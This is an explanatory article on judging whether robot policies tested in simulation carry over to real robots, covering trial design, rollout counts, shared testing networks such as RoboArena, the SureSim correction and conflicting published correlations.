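In walking, the most important physical parameters are those of the robot itself, so a developer can measure its legs and motors once and use the values in every later simulation. The ground varies, but randomization can cover a range of slopes and friction levels. A robot arm, by contrast, constantly handles new objects, each with its own shape, weight and surface.

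Small errors are also easier to correct in walking than in grasping. A robot whose foot lands a centimetre from the planned spot can usually adjust with its next step, but a gripper that closes a centimetre off may knock the cup over, leaving the policy in a situation its training may not have included. Object replays are sensitive to small shifts, which shows how quickly such errors can change the outcome.

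Truong and colleagues could leave the legs out of their simulation only because Spot came with a working controller. They say that learning to walk, like fine work with a robot hand, still needs accurate physics. A company that buys a walking robot can therefore train its navigation policy with simple simulated motion, but one that builds its own has to measure motor delay, joint friction and battery voltage first.

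## Running the physical trials and weighing both kinds of evidence

Every claim that a policy transfers depends on trials with a physical robot, and often on very few. Truong and colleagues tested their best training method in 15 attempts with a four-legged robot, and the robot in *MolmoB0T* tried nine doors. Careless trials can also make a good simulator look bad, because researchers judge a simulator by how well it predicts the scores from those trials.

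### Setting up a fair trial

Suppose a delivery company wants to know whether its robot reaches café doors more often with a new policy than with the old one. It should first draw starting states (street, position and heading) at random from those the robot will meet at work. A hand-picked set tends to favour places where someone has already seen the robot succeed.

Both policies should then run from every state on the list. Suppose the old policy reaches the door from 28 of 50 starts and the new one from 35. If each policy had its own 50 starts, the standard error of the 14-point difference would be 9.6 points, so the difference could easily be luck. With shared starts, only those where one policy succeeds and the other fails contribute to the difference. If the new policy alone succeeded from eight starts and the old one alone from one, the standard error falls to 5.7 points, and the new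 policy is probably better.

Resetting a trial to its starting state takes some care. A robot on a pavement can go back to a chalk mark. For objects on a table, a tester can lay a saved photograph over the live camera image and move the objects until the two match.

The order of the trials should be random, because light, battery charge and the tester's skill all change during the day. If the old policy runs in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, the tester could mistake the effect of low sun for a difference between the policies. A coin toss at each start can decide which policy goes first.

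The people who place the robot, stop a run or judge a near miss shouldn't know which policy is running. A colleague can arrange this by loading the policies under code names. If a second person scores some of the same videos, the team can measure how often the two scorers disagree.

Before starting, the team should write down the definition of success, the time limit, the faults that justify a repeat and the number of rollouts. A team that stops as soon as its policy is ahead will sometimes stop during a lucky streak, and ordinary confidence intervals don't account for that. According to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, sequential tests for comparing policies reduce the cost of real trials and stay valid even if a team stops early.

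### How many rollouts are enough

Most studies base a success rate on about 20 to 40 real trials, according to the same paper. The table gives 95% Wilson confidence intervals for a policy that succeeds in 60% of its rollouts and for one that succeeds in all of them.

| Rollouts | 60% succeed | All succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% to 88% | 57% to 100% |
| 20 | 39% to 78% | 84% to 100% |
| 100 | 50% to 69% | 96% to 100% |

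Five rollouts can show that a policy sometimes works, but little more. Twenty can distinguish a good policy from a poor one, but even 100 can't reliably distinguish two similar policies. If the true success rates are 60% and 70%, a team needs about 350 rollouts of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Starting both policies from the same initial conditions can reduce that number.

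Repeats from the same start count for less than new starts. If a team makes m attempts from each start and the outcomes from one start have correlation ρ, then n rollouts are worth only

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 20 starts, five attempts from each and a correlation of 0.5, the 100 rollouts are worth about 33. A team with time for 100 rollouts should therefore use as many different starts as it can.

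### Sharing robots

Few laboratories can run hundreds of trials in varied places, so some have begun to pool their trials. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of seven universities that own the same robot set-up, called DROID, with a Franka arm, a gripper and several cameras. A central server picks two policies at random and sends a tester their network addresses but not their names. The tester arranges any scene, writes an instruction and runs both policies in turn from closely matched starting conditions. The tester then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which did better and explains why.

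Nobody has to recreate a scene after the two runs, which removes much of the work of standardised testing. But the server then has to combine comparisons from different tasks. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each policy an ability θ and assumes that policy A beats policy B with probability

σ(θ_A − θ_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

This treats every comparison as equally informative, although two policies will usually tie on a task that both find trivial. Atreya and colleagues therefore sort tasks into hidden types, with difficulty τ_t and frequency ν_t:

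P(A beats B) = Σ_t ν_t σ(θ_A + ψ_At − τ_t) [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_Bt − τ_t)]

The term ψ allows a policy to be unusually good or bad at one type of task. Each part of the sum is roughly the chance that A succeeds at the task and B fails. Suppose A has ability 1, B has ability 0 and both ψ terms are zero. On a task of difficulty 0.5, A alone succeeds 39% of the time and B alone 14%. On a very easy task, with difficulty −4, the figures are 2% and under 1%, so the result is little help in telling which policy is better. The program estimates all these values from the testers' preferences.

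The team tested seven policies in 612 pairwise comparisons. To check the result, they also ran every policy on every task, which brought the total to 4,284 rollouts. With the same number of rollouts, the pairwise method came closer to this full ranking than conventional testing at one site did. But the ranking applies to the tasks the testers chose, so a company still needs its own trials to learn how often a policy will succeed in its kitchen.

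*AutoEval* (2025), by contrast, keeps the scene fixed. A trained network classifies each attempt as a success or failure, and another policy puts the objects back, so the robot can run trials day and night with little supervision. The results closely matched those of trials run by people. The project opened two of these stations to the public, so anyone can submit a policy online and receive a report.

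Automatic judging has its own bias. If the judging network labels 5% of failures as successes and makes no other mistakes, a policy with a true success rate of 20% will score 24%, while one at 60% will score 62%. Weak policies gain more than strong ones, so the gap between them shrinks.

### Correcting simulated scores with paired trials

A company that has both a few real trials and many simulated ones can combine them. SureSim, the method in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, takes the average simulated score and adds the average difference between reality and simulation, measured on a small set of paired runs. In its simplest form, the estimate of the real success rate is

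(1/N) Σ_j f_j + (1/n) Σ_i (y_i − f_i)

The first sum covers N simulated runs with scores f_j. The second covers n pairs of runs in which the policy started from the same state, once in reality with score y_i and once in simulation with score f_i.

Suppose the delivery policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated runs. The company also makes 50 paired runs, with 28 successes on the street and 33 in simulation. The average difference is (28 − 33)/50, or −0.10, so the corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60.

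The precision depends on how often the two members of a pair disagree. Suppose seven pairs succeeded only in simulation and two only in reality. The differences have a variance of 9/50 − 0.10² = 0.17, and the simulated scores have a variance of 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. The standard error is

√(0.21/1,000 + 0.17/50) = 0.060

The 50 street runs alone give a success rate of 0.56 with a standard error of 0.070. To reach a standard error of 0.060 without simulation, the company would need about 68 street runs, so the simulator saves it about 18. The 1,000 simulated runs alone have a much smaller standard error, 0.014, but they estimate the success rate in simulation rather than on the street.

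Now suppose the totals are the same but 13 pairs succeeded only in simulation and eight only in reality. The estimate is still 0.60, but the variance of the differences rises to 21/50 − 0.10² = 0.41 and the standard error to 0.092. The company would do better to use the real trials alone. With these totals, the correction helps if 11 or fewer pairs disagree and hurts if 13 or more do.

In general, with plenty of simulated runs, the correction helps when the correlation between paired outcomes is greater than s_f/(2s_y), where s_f and s_y are the standard deviations of the simulated and real scores. If the two standard deviations are equal, the threshold is 0.5. The correlation is 0.64 in the first example and 0.13 in the second. These correlations compare single runs of one policy, so a simulator can rank policies almost perfectly and still fall below the threshold. In that case, more simulated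 runs won't make the correction useful, because they reduce only the first term under the square root, which is already tiny.

### What SureSim saved

SureSim tested its method on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. A program made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. Policies used the same random seed in simulation and on the real robot. For every real starting position, SureSim also averaged 20 simulated runs from positions within a 2-centimetre square, because one simulated run predicts one real run poorly.

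The first policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the team tested whether it could handle other objects. With 60 paired objects and 700 extra simulated ones, the correlation was 0.72, and the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. The team estimates that adding the simulated trials reduced the number of real trials needed for an interval this narrow by over 25%. For the second policy, a version of π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%.

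When the team left out the hardest of π0's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer helped. The simulator evidently captured the difference between the hardest position and the other three, but not the smaller differences among those three.

The correction is valid only if the paired runs are a random sample of the situations in the simulated runs. The team couldn't fully meet this condition, because the extra simulated objects came from a different collection. They removed objects with no real counterpart, such as plates, but the rest may still have been easier or harder to grasp than the real ones. A delivery company can avoid the problem by copying all its simulated streets from real ones and running its real trials on a random sample of those streets.

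### Four studies that seem to disagree

Published comparisons of simulated and real scores reach very different conclusions. Kim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, and *Genie Sim Benchmark* (November 2026) reports 0.97. *H2RBench* reports 0.89 or 0.97, depending on the training data. *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (2026), which presents the scoring system PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5, reports rank correlations of only 0.18 to 0.58 and concludes that simulated performance can't represent real performance. Its data come from RoboDojo, a benchmark with separate leaderboards for simulated and real tasks.

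| Study | What each point is | Where the real scores come from | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | A policy | 752 RoboArena picking tasks, not matched to the simulated rooms | Pearson 0.96, Spearman 0.98 |
| *Genie Sim Benchmark* | A task on one type of robot, with a policy trained for it | Trials in layouts matched one by one | Pearson 0.97 |
| *H2RBench* | A training method on one task | Separate policies trained with real robot data | Pearson 0.89 with human demonstrations, 0.97 without |
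| *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* | A policy | A leaderboard that shares only some tasks with the simulated one | Spearman 0.18 to 0.58 |

One possible explanation is that the points represent different things. In *Genie Sim Benchmark*, the 22 real scores run from 0.24 for stacking blocks to 1.00 for sorting fruit, so much of the correlation comes from differences between tasks. The benchmark did not compare any two policies on the same task and robot. However, three types of robot attempted the same three tasks, which allows a small comparison within each task. Simulation ranked seven of the nine pairs of robots correctly, and the real scores in the other two pairs were only 0.02 apart. The simulator can therefore detect large differences within a task, at least between robots.

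The simulated and real scores in that study differ by 0.04 on average, less than many repeated real tests would differ from each other. If a policy succeeds 70% of the time, two batches of 50 real rollouts will differ by about 7 points on average by chance. *Genie Sim Benchmark* gives partial credit for the stages of a task, which reduces this random variation, and the matched layouts probably reduce it further.

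In *H2RBench*, much of the disagreement comes from one training method, AMPLIFY. Without it, the Mean Maximum Rank Violation (MMRV) falls from 0.060 to 0.007. AMPLIFY learns from the paths that objects and hands follow in videos. The simulated demonstrations, produced by a motion planner, were smoother than the real ones, in which people steered the robot. The team thinks this difference hurt AMPLIFY's performance in reality. If so, the mismatch came from the training data rather than the simulated test.

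Tuning a simulator on the data used to judge it could also inflate a correlation. *Genie Sim Benchmark* compared 14 of the 22 pairs before and after fitting the simulator to measurements of robots and objects, and the correlation rose only from 0.952 to 0.967, so tuning explains little of its result. Kim and colleagues tested policies without any extra training on their simulated tasks. *H2RBench* adjusted friction for some objects but doesn't report the correlation without this change.

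Kim and colleagues and RoboDojo both compare policies, so the points can't explain why their results differ. But their tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Kim and colleagues count a pick as successful if the robot lifts the object by 1 centimetre, whereas RoboDojo's tasks include hanging mugs and inserting tubes. Kim and colleagues' evidence is also weaker for opening and closing than for picking. The correlations were positive, but the error bars were wider because there were fewer real trials.

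The wording of an instruction can change the performance gap between two policies. In Kim and colleagues' simulator, π0.5 beat π0 by 14 points with some instructions, but by no more than 1 point when the wording was common in the policies' training data. A comparison of simulated and real trials should therefore use the same wording in both.

### Nine models on two leaderboards

RoboDojo's published scores can be used to test whether difficult tasks and similar policies explain the low correlations. Nine models appear on both leaderboards. "Progress" is the average furthest point a model reached in a task, as estimated from video by another network.

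| Model | Real success | Simulated success | Real progress | Simulated progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 17.1% | 8.7% | 59.9% | 46.6% |
| InternVLA-A1 | 4.7% | 2.1% | 30.4% | 22.3% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 3.5% | 3.8% | 27.1% | 27.7% |
| GalaxeaVLA | 2.4% | 6.3% | 29.4% | 26.1% |
| X-VLA | 2.4% | 6.3% | 37.2% | 39.8% |
| π0 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 27.0% | 26.2% |
| StarVLA-α | 1.8% | 4.2% | 17.9% | 27.1% |
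| GR00T-N1.7 | 0.6% | 2.1% | 31.6% | 25.4% |
| Spirit v1.5 | 0% | 1.7% | 29.7% | 15.0% |

Eight of the nine models succeeded in less than 5% of real attempts. InternVLA-A1's rate corresponds to 8 successes in 170 attempts and π0's to 3, a difference that chance could easily produce. A second round of real trials might put such similar scores in a different order, so no simulator could be expected to reproduce the original one.

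The choice of statistic matters a lot for the progress scores. The Spearman correlation between simulated and real scores is 0.18, the lowest that the study reports, but the Pearson correlation is 0.75. Simulation correctly ranked π0.5 first and X-VLA second. It got the order of the other seven wrong, but six of those were within 5 points of one another in the real trials. These small reversals greatly lower the Spearman correlation, while the Pearson correlation depends mostly on π0.5's large lead.

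Neither correlation is enough to judge how good the simulator is. With only nine models, the 95% intervals from Fisher's method are about −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.18 and −0.14 to 0.90 for 0.58. The two leaderboards also share only six tasks, so a model could rank differently on them because it is better at the tasks on one. RoboDojo's results are therefore weak evidence against simulation in general, but they show that a developer can't use the simulated leaderboard to choose among models that all nearly always fail.

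### Failing in the same way

Differences between studies make it hard to compare simulators, so it is fairer to run the same policies in several of them. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, from June 2026, did this with five VLAs, nine tabletop tasks and three simulators: VLA-Arena, SIMPLER and REALM. REALM combines realistic images with a controller matched to the real robot's. The team changed the scene's appearance, object positions, the wording of instructions or the objects themselves. They ran 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real rollouts.

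| Simulator | Average Spearman correlation | Average Pearson correlation | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

The results behind the averages differ widely depending on what changed. VLA-Arena's ranking of the five policies matched the real one exactly when the wording changed, but had no correlation with it when the appearance changed. A developer should therefore check a simulator on the kind of change that matters for the job.

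The team argues that a simulator should also make policies fail as they do in reality. They compare the patterns with their sensitivity score, which is 0 for the least harmful change and 1 for the most harmful. For example, if a policy succeeds 60% of the time with new lighting, 50% with new wording, 40% with moved objects and 20% with unfamiliar objects, the scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. These are the averages over the five policies:

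| Setting | Appearance | Wording | Positions | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.008 | 0.241 | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| REALM | 0.000 | 0.473 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.095 | 0.031 | 1.000 | 0.297 |
| SIMPLER | 0.540 | 0.340 | 0.670 | Not tested |

Only REALM ranked all four changes in the same order as the real trials, so a developer who used it to decide what training data to collect would rightly start with new objects. However, the formula always gives one change a 0 and another a 1, so random variation can look like a strong pattern when a policy's success rates are all close together.

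The team also found that simulators with more realistic patterns of failure ranked policies better. This is plausible, but the team compared only three simulators, and three items fall into a given order by chance one time in six.

The real trials are the study's main limitation. Each combination of policy, task and change had five rollouts, so three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 23% to 88%. The rankings are more reliable because they average over the nine tasks, which gives about 45 rollouts per policy for each type of change. The standard error can still reach 7 points, enough to reverse the order of policies with similar scores. A random ranking of five policies would reach a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more about one time in nine. REALM's lead is more convincing because it scored at least 0.6 for every type of change, although the same five policies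 took part each time.

When the team gave the policies extra training in REALM, ten demonstrations per task worked better than five or 20. But the team chose ten by comparing the results with the same real trials, so a developer should treat it as a starting point and check it with policies that weren't used to choose it.

### Checking a published claim

These questions can help a reader judge a claim that simulated results carry over to a robot:

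1. How many real rollouts were there? Counts are more informative than percentages, since 80% could mean 4 out of 5. Repeats from the same start add less than new starts.
2. Who chose the starting states, and when? A random list drawn up before the trials is more convincing than a set of examples chosen afterwards.
3. Did the testers know which policy was running? This matters most when people reset the scene by hand or award partial credit.
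4. Did the same policies run in simulation and in reality, with the same instructions, time limits and definition of success? If not, the comparison also measures those differences.
5. What does each point on the plot represent: a policy, a task or a combination of the two?
6. How far apart are the real scores? If they are almost equal, a low rank correlation says little against the simulator, and a low MMRV says little in its favour.
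7. Is there an error measure, such as the mean absolute error, as well as a correlation?
8. Did the team adjust the simulator, the policies or the scoring after seeing the real results? If so, look for a second test with new policies or places.
9. Do policies fail for the same reasons in both settings? A matching success rate can hide different weaknesses, as it did for Gervet and colleagues' modular policy.
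10. What is the alternative? A claim that simulated training helps needs a comparison with a strong policy trained without it. A claim that simulated testing saves money needs a comparison with the real trials alone.
11. How far does the claim go beyond the test? A result for one arm picking up rigid objects is weak evidence about folding towels, and weaker still about a delivery robot on a crowded pavement.
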